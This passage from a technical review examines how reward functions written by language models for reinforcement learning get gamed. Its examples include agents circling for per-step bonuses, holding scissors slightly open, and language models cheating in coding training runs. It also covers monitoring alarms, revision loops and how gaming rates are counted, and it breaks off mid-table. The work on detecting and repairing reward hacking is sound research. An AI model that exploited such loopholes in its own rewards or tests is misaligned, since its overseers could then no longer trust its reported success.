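Suppose 12 moves are left at the start, so the potential there is −0.24. Every policy now gets 0.24 from shaping over the whole episode. The 18-step route gets a total of 0.82 + 0.24 = 1.06, the 50-step route 0.81, and pushing against a wall only 0.24, so the ranking is now correct. The drawback is that someone has to write the route-finding code that calculates `moves_left`.

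*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes two ways of shaping rewards for walking robots. Ordinary shaping rewards the robot at every step for the current value of a quantity, while potential-based shaping rewards it for improving that value.

A reviewer who adds up the rewards for a short loop in the new code may be surprised to get a positive total. Moving forward from the start earns 0.022 and moving back loses 0.018, which leaves about 0.005 after discounting (ignoring the turns). Standing still for two steps earns the same 0.005. In both cases, the agent receives part of the 0.24 that every policy gets, but earlier, so it will receive correspondingly less later. The door loop in the earlier example totaled exactly zero only because it began at a potential of zero.

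The guarantee has conditions, each easy to break in code. One is that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. The rule also applies to time-outs, so `episode_over` must be true when the agent runs out of steps as well as when it reaches the goal.

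The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Suppose an engineer raises the algorithm's discount factor to 0.999 but forgets to change the 0.99 in the reward code. Standing still at the start until time runs out is then worth about 1.26, while taking the direct route to the goal is worth about 1.22. Standing still is therefore the best policy, even though the formula in the code still looks like potential-based shaping.

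Finally, the potential should depend only on the state, not on the agent's history, as a penalty for making no progress in the last 20 steps does. A potential that changes over time keeps the guarantee under some conditions, but an arbitrary time-dependent bonus does not. Wang, Tang and colleagues did not require their generated rewards to be potential-based, and they note that the rewards therefore carry no guarantee.

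### From the reviewed code to the learner

The learning algorithm may not receive the number that the reviewed function returns. Training programs often pass rewards through wrappers, which are layers of code between the environment and the algorithm. Some wrappers clip rewards to a fixed range, and others rescale them.

Clipping rewards can reverse the ranking of two behaviors. Suppose the reward code gives 10 for reaching the goal and 0.02 for each forward action. Reaching the goal in 50 steps is then worth 6.90 and pushing against a wall is worth 2.00, so the code passes the check. If a wrapper caps each reward at 1, reaching the goal is worth 1.39, while pushing against the wall is still worth 2.00.

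Dividing all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, but subtracting their average adds the same bonus or penalty at every step. Müller and Kudenko point out that this can change the best policy when episodes end, because the agent then stops receiving the bonus or penalty.

Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, traced this path in Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. They checked five things:

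- whether the reward is right about the game
- whether it reaches the learner
- whether the learner's update uses it as described
- whether the move that the agent chooses is the one the program plays
- whether the test results are independent evidence

In some training runs by Luan, Xin and colleagues, the extra reward came from a table of moves that a language model had scored in advance. The training program added a score only when the current situation exactly matched an entry. It found a match for 34% of its queries in one set of runs and 43% in another, and the extra reward was zero for the rest. Reading only the table would not have revealed this. The table also wrongly gave positive scores to 556 of the 3,444 moves that the researchers classed as avoidable mistakes.

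The update was wrong in a different way. According to the method's description, moves from games with poor results should have had negative weights, so that the agent would learn to avoid them. But the logs show a weight of +0.25 for a batch with a clearly negative result, and all 1,400 logged values in a later set of runs lie between 0.25 and 1.25. Training therefore seems to have taught the agent to copy losing moves too, though less strongly. The logged values are batch averages, so they don't show the weights of individual moves.

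The program that carried out the moves also had a fault. In one game, the agent chose a column that was already full. After three failed attempts, the program played the first column instead, although two other columns would have won immediately. A reviewer who saw only the result might have blamed the reward.

These rewards were stored scores rather than code, but the same faults can occur around any reward function. As a simple safeguard, an engineer can record the rewards used in the learner's update, run the reviewed function on the same states and actions, and compare the results. The engineer should be able to explain every difference.

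### What reading can't show

A reviewer can only calculate the return of behaviour that someone has thought of. The table includes pushing against a wall because the grid world has few actions and simple rules. A simulated robot with a dozen joints can move in far more ways, and some of them depend on how the simulator handles friction and contact. The people who wrote a reward for stacking blocks did not foresee the arm flipping the block over, though they could easily have calculated the return for it if they had.

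Knox and colleagues add a check for after training. When the agent does something undesirable, the reviewer takes the recorded rollout, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Loopholes that only limit the agent's performance are harder to notice, even in a recording.

The calculations identify the policy that earns the most reward, but an agent does not always learn that policy. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that their agent walked in circles. If its reward code tested only the action, as the short version does, pushing against a wall would have earned more than walking in circles. An agent can likewise fail to learn the intended behaviour, even when that behaviour would earn the most reward.

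Müller and Kudenko tested potential-based shaping on a 25×25 grid. They set the potential of each state to its true value under the best policy, which should be the most helpful guidance possible. The learning algorithm keeps an estimate of the return from each action. The agent soon learned the route when these estimates all started at 0, but it had not settled on one after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. The reward was the same each time, so inspecting its code would not have revealed the difference.

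Even a sensible reward with the right sign may not help. Luan and colleagues trained some Connect Four agents with a reward for the final result only, and others with an added rule-based reward for individual moves. Across three training runs of each kind, agents won 57.2% of their test games without the extra reward and 46.7% with it. When they were trained with the sign of the extra reward reversed, the win rate fell to 2.8%, so the agents were clearly responding to it. But with only three runs each, the difference between 57.2% and 46.7% could be due to chance.

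## Watching training and revising the reward

Once an agent is training, the designer can see which behaviour the reward produces. The training program can log each reward component, the total reward and the task metric, and record rollouts on video. Any of these can expose gaming that nobody spotted in the code, but all are easy to misread.

### Reading the logs

Ma and colleagues print several of the logs behind Eureka's reward reflections, including one from the robot-hand search that began with only a rotation component.

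| | First record | Second record | Last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation component | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Targets reached in a row | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 |
| Episode length in steps | 7 | 384 | 434 |

The component stopped rising almost immediately, while the hand kept getting better at the task. Eureka tells GPT-4 that the learning algorithm cannot optimise a flat component, but that would be wrong here. The simulator sets a new target as soon as the hand reaches the old one, so even a skilled hand probably spends most of its time turning towards the next target.

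A component can also stay flat because the agent rarely meets its condition. In the human-written reward for pouring from a kettle, the component for bringing the spout to the bucket counts only when, for each hand, the distances from the five fingertips to the handle add up to less than 0.7. In the recorded run, the right hand's total fell from 0.93 to about 0.4, but the left hand's stayed at around 0.85. The spout component averaged 0.03, and the success rate never passed 1%. The left hand was probably too far from the handle most of the time for the component to count.

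These figures are averages over many simulated copies of the robot, so they can obscure differences between copies. A success rate of 50% could mean that every copy succeeds half the time, or that half of them always succeed and the other half do something else.

When an agent games the reward, the logs usually show one repeatable component supplying nearly all of the total. The table compares calculated figures for two agents in the 8×8 key-and-door world. One agent gets one bonus for the key and one for the door, but hasn't yet found the goal. The other gets 0.02 for every forward action and circles a 3×6 room until time runs out.

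| Signal | Has not found the goal yet | Circles for the forward bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Goal component | 0 | 0 |
| Other components | 0.20 and 0.25, once each | 0.02, about 500 times |
| Total reward | 0.45 | about 10 |
| Episode length | 640 steps | 640 steps |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% |
| Video | Wanders beyond the open door | Walks round the first room |

Success rate and episode length are the same for both. The logs differ most clearly in how often each component gives a reward in an episode, which a training program can easily count.

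Some faults appear only on video. When Ma and colleagues trained a humanoid to run, it first squat-jumped forward, then waddled with its torso low, and then hopped on one foot. All three gaits earn reward for forward speed, so someone reading only a log of that speed could not have distinguished them from running.

### An automatic alarm and a revision loop

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues automated this kind of monitoring. They tested it in 13 environments, nine of them grid worlds and four of them simulated robots, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the rewards. Most results are averages over ten runs, each with its own reward function. The loop works like this:

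1. Haiku writes a reward function from a description of the environment.
2. A new agent trains on it for 500 episodes, or 200 for the robots. This short run is called a probe.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, the program compares the agent's results with fixed thresholds and issues any warnings that apply.
5. Haiku receives its old code, the results, the warnings and a list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.

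Haiku can revise the function up to three times. An agent then trains from scratch on the latest version, for 3,000 episodes in the grid worlds. The third revision is not tested before this full run. Unlike Eureka, the loop keeps the latest version even if an earlier one did better.

The program can issue three warnings:

| Warning | Mean reward per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% |
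| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% |
| Plateau | Any | Between 10% and 70%, and up by less than 5 points |

The plateau warning also requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never appear after a 500-episode probe.

The threshold for the reward-hacking warning is low. The prompt allows single bonuses of up to 0.5, so an agent that earns 0.3 for the key and 0.3 for the door but hasn't found the goal would trigger it. The rule cannot distinguish this agent from one that collects the same amount by walking in circles.

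### What was wrong with the rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues describe three types of failure. In reward flooding, a bonus given at every step, like the 0.02 for moving forward, outweighs the reward for the task. The agent trained on that reward succeeded only about 5% of the time. With a misread interface, the code uses the wrong action number or a variable that doesn't exist. With weak shaping, the bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

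The researchers labelled the main fault in each of 49 reward functions that had gone through revision, to see how common each type of fault was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the same functions independently.

| Main fault | Functions, by the researchers' labels | Of these, found by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flooding | 23 | 15 |
| Misread interface | 17 | 17 |
| Weak shaping, mixed or none | 9 | 3 |

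Only one of the 49 was a clear case of weak shaping. When Sonnet named flooding or a misread interface, it was right 32 out of 34 times, but it missed about a third of the flooding cases. The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers, and nobody outside the team checked them.

Flooding was the main fault in the robot tasks. In the grid worlds it was misread interfaces, which none of the three warnings covers. If a bonus depends on the wrong action number, the agent may never receive it, so both reward and success stay near zero. Haiku would then get the warning that its shaping is too weak, and might increase the bonus without fixing the action number.

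### One repair, step by step

Wang, Tang and colleagues print the history of one reward for the 8×8 key-and-door task.

| Version | Main features | Success in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key | 29% |
| First revision | No bonus for holding the key; a bonus for getting further along the map's horizontal axis than before | 67% |
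| Second revision | Key and door bonuses raised to 0.5; more bonuses for exploring | 78% |

The third revision removed the exploration bonuses, set the door bonus at 0.3, and penalised the agent for going 60 steps without moving. An agent trained on it for the full 3,000 episodes succeeded 99% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 78%, which came from a run one-sixth as long.

The first revision removed the real fault, a bonus of 0.01 per step. That is slightly above 1% of the goal reward, the level at which, by the earlier arithmetic, an agent starts to gain by stalling. But the first draft could not have triggered any warning under the published thresholds. Its 29% success rate was too high for the first two warnings, and the probe was too short for the third. If the program used the success rate printed in the paper, Haiku must have found the fault from its own code, the training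 results and the list of common mistakes, which includes adding per-step bonuses.

### Results in 13 environments

The table gives the success rate over the last 100 episodes of training. For the two running robots in the last rows, which have no definition of success, it gives the average return.

| Environment | No shaping | First draft | Revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
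| Key and door, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Lava gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Unlock and pick up | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| The same, with a blocked door | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Six rooms in a row | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Obstructed maze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
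| Two-joint arm | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Seven-joint arm | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

Revision helped most on the 8×8 key-and-door task and the key corridor. Both gains over the first drafts were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the other environments, the gains were smaller or absent, and on three of the hardest grid worlds no reward of any kind got the agent past 8%.

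In the lava and four-room worlds, agents performed best, or nearly best, with no reward shaping. The first drafts of the shaping made performance worse, and revising them recovered only part of the loss, so removing the shaping would have worked better.

The row above uses corrected figures for the lava world, where Wang, Tang and colleagues fixed how they count successes. Their main results still list the old figures, including 88.8% for revised rewards. The correction left agents without shaping at 64.4% but sharply lowered the figures for generated rewards, as would happen if the old method sometimes counted shaped reward as success. If so, the task metric was faulty and made a harmful reward look like the best one.

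The revised rewards also had the benefit of 1,500 extra training episodes from the three probes. To check whether this explained the gains, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained agents on the first-draft rewards for 4,500 episodes. Success on the key-and-door task stayed at about 58%, but in the corridor it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%. Extra training alone could therefore explain some of the improvement in the corridor, but not on the key-and-door task.

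### Which part of the feedback helped

Haiku's revisions might have been better because of the warnings, or because it had another try. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the feedback.

| What Haiku received | Key and door, 8×8 | Key corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback (first draft) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
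| Results, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Revisions based only on training results did worse than first drafts in the corridor, and also on the task of unlocking a door and picking up a box (6.8% compared with 15.8%). A low success rate shows that something is wrong but not what to change.

The list of common mistakes helped most in the corridor, where it raised success by 59 points. It added 19 points on the key-and-door task, but with ten runs, that gain could be due to chance.

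The evidence for the warnings is weaker. They added 10 points on one task and 16 on the other, and both 95% intervals include zero. On the key-and-door task, one run accounts for almost all of the difference. In that run, the agent succeeded 1% of the time without the warnings and 100% of the time with them, which raises the average of the ten runs by 9.9 points. The warnings may have caused that improvement, or Haiku may have happened to write a better revision the second time.

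The useful part was therefore mostly a fixed text that the researchers wrote in advance. It is fairly specific to these environments, since it states which action numbers mean turning left and moving forward. It also lists likely mistakes, which someone has to know beforehand.

### Moving the advice into the first prompt

If most of the benefit comes from a fixed list, that list could go into the first prompt, before any training. Wang, Tang and colleagues did this in the three-model comparison described earlier, where the thorough prompt warned about common mistakes. Each revised reward started from the same first draft as the reward it was compared with, and the agents trained on the two rewards used the same random seed.

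| Model | Task | First draft | Revised | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Key and door | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Key corridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Key and door | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Key corridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key and door | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
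| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key corridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six changes is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the key-and-door task, a better first prompt gave Haiku most of the benefit that revision did. In the corridor, Haiku's revisions did slightly worse than its first drafts.

But the test was too small to rule out a useful effect. With Opus 5 in the corridor, four of the ten runs improved, six stayed the same and none got worse. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, all four would go the same way 2 times in 16, which gives a p-value of 0.125. Correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.75. This is the lowest value that four changes could give, however large the improvements. Revision may well help Opus 5 on this task, but more runs are needed to find out.

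Another alternative to revising one draft is to write several and choose the best. With Haiku's basic prompt and the same number of training episodes, the best of three independent drafts reached 92.3% on the key-and-door task and 60.1% in the corridor. With the better prompt, Wang, Tang and colleagues also tested a small search that starts with two drafts, keeps the better one, revises it twice using only training results and then picks the best version. It reached 98.4% and 61.7%, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the loop with warnings. None of these differences is statistically clear, but they give no reason to prefer the warnings over keeping the best-scoring version.

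Wang, Tang and colleagues estimate that the calls to the three models for the comparison in the table cost only $9.49 in total. But revision can introduce new errors. The program rejected 29 of DeepSeek's attempted revisions before it had 80 valid functions, for reasons such as importing forbidden libraries.

### False alarms

A false alarm can do harm, because the model may respond by removing a part of the reward that works. The clearest case is HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two running robots. They have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the mean reward for HalfCheetah was around 2,000. These numbers always satisfy the rule for reward hacking, so the warning appeared after every probe, and Haiku kept deleting useful reward components in response.

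Wang, Tang and colleagues replaced the rule for these robots with one based on the trend in the return. It gives a warning if the average return in the second half of the probe is less than 90% of that in the first half, or if the two differ by less than 5%. The new rule ended the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the robots. HalfCheetah's average return rose from 2,040 to 2,215, about the same as with a first draft of the reward, and Hopper's fell from 525 to 472. Hopper mainly needed more training. With no shaping, its return rose from 453 to 882 when training was extended from 1,000 episodes to 1,600.

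The evidence for false alarms in the grid worlds is much weaker. Wang, Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one type of warning switched off at a time, running each version three times.

| Warnings | Key and door, 8×8 | Key corridor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93% | 71% |
| Without "reward hacking" | 95% | 100% |
| Without "shaping too weak" | 64% | 100% |
| Without "plateau" | 97% | 18% |

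Because success rose from 71% to 100%, they conclude that the reward-hacking warning was prompting unnecessary revisions in the corridor. That is plausible, given how low the threshold is, but a rise of 29 points could easily be chance. The plateau warning could never appear in a 500-episode probe, yet success fell by 53 points, from 71% to 18%, when it was switched off.

The corridor results vary widely, and the headline success rate of 86.7% is near the top of the range. The same loop gave 86.7% over ten runs, 71% over three and 55.2% over five. With the better prompt, it gave 46.5% over ten. In the five-run test, success rose to 86.8% when Haiku no longer received text descriptions of events in the game, perhaps because the descriptions had led it to write overly specific conditions.

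### Revision from human comments

A person watching a video of an agent can notice things that the training logs don't record. In Text2Reward, the user sees the trained agent's learning curve and a video of its behavior, but not the code, and gives feedback in ordinary language. GPT-4 then rewrites the reward function, and training starts again.

This is how Xie and colleagues resolved the ambiguous instruction to lie down. The four-legged robot first lay down the wrong way up. The user replied that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and the next policy did what they wanted. The first reward was a valid reading of the instruction. Searching over more drafts would not have settled the question, because only the user knew which way up the robot should be.

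Comments can also help with a task the agent fails to learn. Xie and colleagues tried this with stacking one cube on another, where the robot has to reach the first cube, grasp it, place it on the second and let go without disturbing it. They gave two rounds of feedback on each of six reward functions by GPT-4, three written with an example and three without. Feedback could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100% for functions written with the example. The functions written without it were worse to begin with, and feedback helped them less.

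A user who sees only the video can describe what went wrong but not which line of code caused it, so GPT-4 has to work that out. This is probably easier when most of the code is right. The researchers gave the feedback themselves. They looked only at the videos and curves, but they knew what a reward for this task should contain, so people without that background might give less useful comments.

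Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Eureka's humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and a person's comment replaced the usual reward reflection.

| Round | Main change to the reward | What the person reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards forward speed; penalises effort and falling | It squat-jumps forward |
| 2 | Rewards alternating legs and an upright torso; penalises jumping | It walks like a duck, with its torso low |
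| 3 | Rewards height; penalises a low torso | It hops on one foot |
| 4 | Penalises unequal use of the legs and fast rotation | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared |
| 5 | Restores that penalty | |

Each comment fixed one problem, but the next policy had another. Some of these problems may have come from faults in the code that the comments didn't address. For instance, the component for alternating legs rewards the absolute difference between two joint positions. Alternating brings the joints level in every stride, so a robot earns more by holding them apart all the time, which would favor hopping on one leg.

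The penalty for jumping probably did nothing. According to a comment in the code, it applies when both feet are off the ground, but the code reads items 54 and 55 in the list of 108 observations. In the environment code that Ma and colleagues print, those items are the forces in two of the robot's joints, and the force sensors are at items 75 to 86. A working version would have penalized normal running, since both feet leave the ground in every stride.

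Unlike the others, the fourth comment is about the reward function and not the robot's behaviour. The person noticed that GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso without mentioning it. GPT-4 had also dropped the reward for height, which the person didn't bring up.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos of the resulting humanoid and the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the one shaped by human comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. The students were not involved in the research and saw the videos in random order, so the preference is probably real. But all 20 judged the same pair of robots, so the study shows that human comments can produce a better gait but doesn't measure how often they do.

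The preference also reveals a flaw in the task metric. Eureka scores the humanoid only on how fast it moves forward, so the automatic search would have rejected the robot that most people liked better.

### Choosing a repair

The right change to the reward depends on the fault:

| What the designer sees | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats an event, such as opening a door, to collect its bonus again | Pay the bonus once per episode |
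| A useful activity, such as exploring, continues long after it has stopped helping | Cap the total it can earn in an episode |
| The reward has the right components, but one drowns out the others | Rebalance the weights |
| The agent earns high reward, but the video shows it breaking an unstated requirement | Add the missing component |
| The task metric is high, but the video shows that the agent has not done the task | Change the task metric |
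| A bonus never pays, or pays for the wrong event | Correct the code against the documentation |

The first two repairs need the reward function to keep a record of the rewards it has already given. In the interface that Wang, Tang and colleagues use, this record is stored in a variable called `state`, which keeps its contents during an episode and resets at the end.

```
# pay the door bonus once
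if door_open and not state.get("door_paid", False):
    r += 0.1
    state["door_paid"] = True

# cap the forward bonus at 0.2 per episode
paid = state.get("forward_paid", 0)
bonus = min(0.02, 0.2 - paid) if action == 2 else 0
state["forward_paid"] = paid + bonus
r += bonus
```

After ten forward actions, the second bonus runs out and the agent can earn only the goal reward. The cap has to apply to the episode's total. Limiting the bonus at each step would not help, because 0.02 is already small and the problem is that the agent collects it hundreds of times. Potential-based shaping is an alternative that needs no cap.

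Rebalancing is the right repair for the humanoid whose speed component grew to 204 while posture stayed near 3, but it works poorly for a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. Halving the forward bonus to 0.01 would still leave it slightly above the level at which the agent gets more reward by staying away from the goal. A much smaller bonus would be safe but might no longer guide the agent, so it is usually simpler to give the bonus only once.

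Adding a component is the riskiest of these changes, because the new component can have loopholes of its own. The designer should compare the new code with the old line by line, since the model may have removed something that was working.

If the task metric is wrong, changing only the reward doesn't help in a system like Eureka, which selects rewards by that metric. The designer has to correct the metric, for example by combining the humanoid's speed with a measure of stability, and then score the earlier candidates again, because one that the search rejected may be the best.

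Sometimes the reward doesn't need repair. Hopper needed longer training, and the agents in the four-room world did better without any shaping. A run with no shaping and the same number of episodes is an easy way to check whether shaping helps before anyone edits the reward.

The designer can also test a repair before retraining by applying the new reward function to saved rollouts. If a rollout in which the agent walks in circles still gets a higher return than one in which it reaches the goal, the repair has failed. A repair that passes this test may still leave other ways to exploit the reward, so the designer still has to watch the next agent.

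## How often generated rewards are gamed

The measured rate at which agents game generated rewards depends on which rewards a researcher counts, what makes a training run count as gamed, and which task metric the run is checked against. These choices can change the rate several times over. A direct count from June 2026 found a rate of about 10% for Eureka and 5% for a newer system, but the paper doesn't give the number of rewards behind either figure.

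### One set of rewards, seven rates

Suppose a language model writes 20 rewards for one task and an engineer trains an agent on each. The numbers are invented.

| What happens | Rewards |
|---|---|
| The code crashes | 4 |
| Neither the reward nor the success rate rises | 4 |
| The reward rises, but success stays near zero | 2 |
| The reward rises, and success peaks at 40% before falling to 5% | 2 |
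| The reward rises, and the agent does the task | 7 |
| The reward rises and the success rate reaches 98%, but the video shows that the agent has not done the task | 1 |

The engineer keeps the last reward function because it has the highest success rate. A run counts as gamed if the agent earns a high reward but succeeds less than 20% of the time.

| Rewards counted | How the engineer judges success | Gamed |
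|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Task metric at the end of training | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The 16 that run | Task metric at the end | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| The 12 that taught the agent something | Task metric at the end | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| The 16 that run | Task metric at its peak | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| The 16 that run | Video at the end | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| The selected one | Task metric at the end | 0 of 1 |
| The selected one | Video at the end | 1 of 1 |

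Someone choosing a language model to write rewards would want a gaming rate for all the rewards it generates, while someone about to use the finished policy needs the rate for selected rewards. The rate can vary widely with the denominator. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained language models to write software, cheating runs made up 12% of all runs in one experiment and 43% of those that earned a positive reward.

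The number of rewards counted as gamed also depends on when researchers measure success. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet with a reward that closely followed the task. Over eight runs, success averaged 22% at its peak and 2% at the end of training. The drop may well come from unstable training, but a count based on final success could classify such runs as gamed. Thresholds can also cause errors, as in the false alarms that Wang, Tang and colleagues had with running robots.

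*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in testing language models, recommends reporting any exploit rate with the number of independent runs, the rule for judging an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. The last item would be especially useful for robots. If success rises after an engineer closes the suspected loophole, the agent had probably been gaming the reward, but if nothing changes, it may have failed to learn.

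### A count over 20 two-handed tasks

The direct count of gamed rewards comes from *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). It covers rewards generated with Eureka and URDP (2025) for 20 simulated tasks in which two robot hands cooperate, the same kind of tasks that Eureka's developers used. In URDP, a language model chooses the reward components and Bayesian optimisation tunes their weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the rewards for both methods, so the figures do not describe Eureka with its original GPT-4.

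| System | Taught nothing | Gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

The first column covers reward functions under which total reward and success rate both stayed near zero. The second covers those under which agents earned high reward but failed the task. Yang, Tong and colleagues describe both patterns in words but give no thresholds, so another team could not repeat the classification exactly.

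The paper also doesn't state whether the count covers every candidate or only the winners. With one selected reward for each of the 20 tasks, every share would be a multiple of 5%, and with five per task, every share would be a whole percentage. The reported 10.4% is neither, so the count probably includes candidates that the search discarded. In the paper's other experiments, Eureka's searches generated their usual 80 rewards per task. At that size, the total here would be 1,600 rewards, of which 10.4% is about 166.

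Even 1,600 rewards, 80 for each of 20 tasks, would give a less certain estimate than that number suggests, because candidates in later rounds are derived from earlier winners and share their faults. An overall rate of 10% could mean that 8 of the 80 rewards are gamed on every task, or that all 80 are gamed on two tasks and none on the other 18. Someone with a new task therefore couldn't use the overall rate alone to predict how many of its rewards would be gamed.

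The rate also depends on when the search stops. Suppose 4 of the first 16 drafts are gamed, the search picks a good one, and each later batch of 16 contains one gamed reward. The overall rate is 25% after the first round, 16% after the second and 10% after the fifth, although the language model has not changed. URDP's lower rate is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If each weighting of the same components counts as a separate reward, one sound design can add dozens of good rewards to the total.

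Yang, Tong and colleagues made this count while proposing a rival method, which gave them a reason to find faults in the older ones. URDP seems to share two authors with the new method, so the team may have known more about running URDP than Eureka. A rate of one in ten is still believable, but an outside team would need the list of rewards and their training curves to check the count.

### The scissors

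The clearest example of gaming in the paper comes from a task where two hands must open a pair of scissors. The language model made "scissors open" a reward component. The agent learned to hold the scissors slightly open, which earned reward at every step, and never opened them properly.

Whether this is gaming in the strict sense depends on how the component is written. Here are two possibilities, with `opening` running from 0 for closed to 1 for fully open:

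```
version_a = 1 if opening > 0.1 else 0
version_b = opening
```

Version A has a loophole because the agent earns as much for barely opening the scissors as for opening them fully, so it has no reason to continue. Under version B, an agent that holds them at 0.2 earns a fifth of what it could get. It is failing to maximise the reward more than it is exploiting it, perhaps because opening the scissors further requires a grip it hasn't found.

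Both versions could produce the same curves, with a rising reward and a success rate near zero. A rule based on those curves would classify both as gamed, but they need different fixes. Version A needs a higher threshold or a reward that grows with the opening. Version B may need only longer training or a component for the grip. If success ends the episode, though, an agent under version B might keep the scissors partly open to continue collecting reward, as with the forward bonus in the grid world.

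### Pruning components with a causal graph

Yang, Tong and colleagues blame such failures on components that sound relevant but do not help the agent succeed. Their other example is a task in which two hands lift a pot. The language model rewarded the pot's lifting speed from moment to moment, and the agent learned nothing. Their remedy is to find out in advance which components affect success, and to tell the language model:

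1. Eureka and URDP write about 140 rewards for 14 training tasks. The researchers give equivalent components a common name, so that the position of the scissors and the position of the pot both become "object position".
2. For each reward, they try 30 different sets of weights and train a policy with each. That comes to 4,200 training runs, or about 50 hours on eight A800 processors.
3. A pretrained model estimates from the results which components influence the success score. A second stage corrects this graph with step-by-step recordings of the robot's movements.
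4. The prompt for a new task lists the links in the graph and their strengths. It tells the language model to set the weight of any component to zero if no path leads from it to the success score.

The language model then writes 16 candidate rewards, and nobody revises them after training. On six tasks that the graph had not covered, the average success rate was 85%. When the language model guessed the graph from the task description instead, the average fell to 9%. The measured graph therefore seems to matter a great deal, and asking a model to think about causes does not replace it.

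It is less clear how much the graph reduces gaming, because the table of gaming rates has no entry for rewards written with it. Yang, Tong and colleagues show training curves for nine tasks on which pruning fixed one of the two problems, but they chose these tasks as examples, so the curves can't be used to estimate a rate.

Varying a component's weight shows whether the component affects success, but not whether an agent can collect its reward repeatedly. Moving forward helps an agent reach a goal, so a graph would probably keep a forward bonus even if it contained a loophole. In the scissors example, opening them is the task, so rewriting the component would be a more natural repair than deleting it.

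A test with a real robot comes closer to measuring the rewards themselves. People steered the robot by remote control through three tasks and recorded 25 successes and 25 failures for each, giving 625 success-failure pairs per task. The test measured how often a generated reward gave the success a higher average reward per step than the failure. A reward unrelated to the outcome would do so about half the time.

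| Task | Reward written without the graph | Reward written with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Lift a pot | 47.9% | 95.3% |
| Open scissors | 51.3% | 94.5% |

This is an automated form of comparing whole rollouts, and others have used the idea as a filter. In their racing system, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues score each new reward by how well it agrees with earlier preferences between agents:

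score = 2 × (share of pairs ranked correctly) − 1

A score of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the reward is no better than chance, and −1 means it gets every pair wrong. The scissors reward written without the graph scores 0.03, and the one written with it scores 0.89.

The improvement is large, but a reward can pass this test and still be gamed. People produced the failures used in the test, while training pushes an agent towards failures that receive high reward. The test also averages the reward over time, but an agent maximises the total, so the test would not detect an agent that prolongs a mediocre attempt to collect more reward.

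### Generated and human-written rewards

Gaming is also common with rewards that people write, so a gaming rate for generated rewards is most informative when compared with the rate for human-written ones. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained robots with both human-written and generated rewards on 16 simulated tasks. Twelve were tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and four were for a humanoid, such as delivering a package. They compared Eureka, run with GPT-5, to their own system, RDA, in which GPT-5 also uses videos of the trained robot to revise the reward.

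Besides the success rate, they measured how well the robot followed the instruction. GPT-4.1 watched five videos of each policy and rated each video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. Both measures below run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Arm: success | Arm: follows instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instruction |
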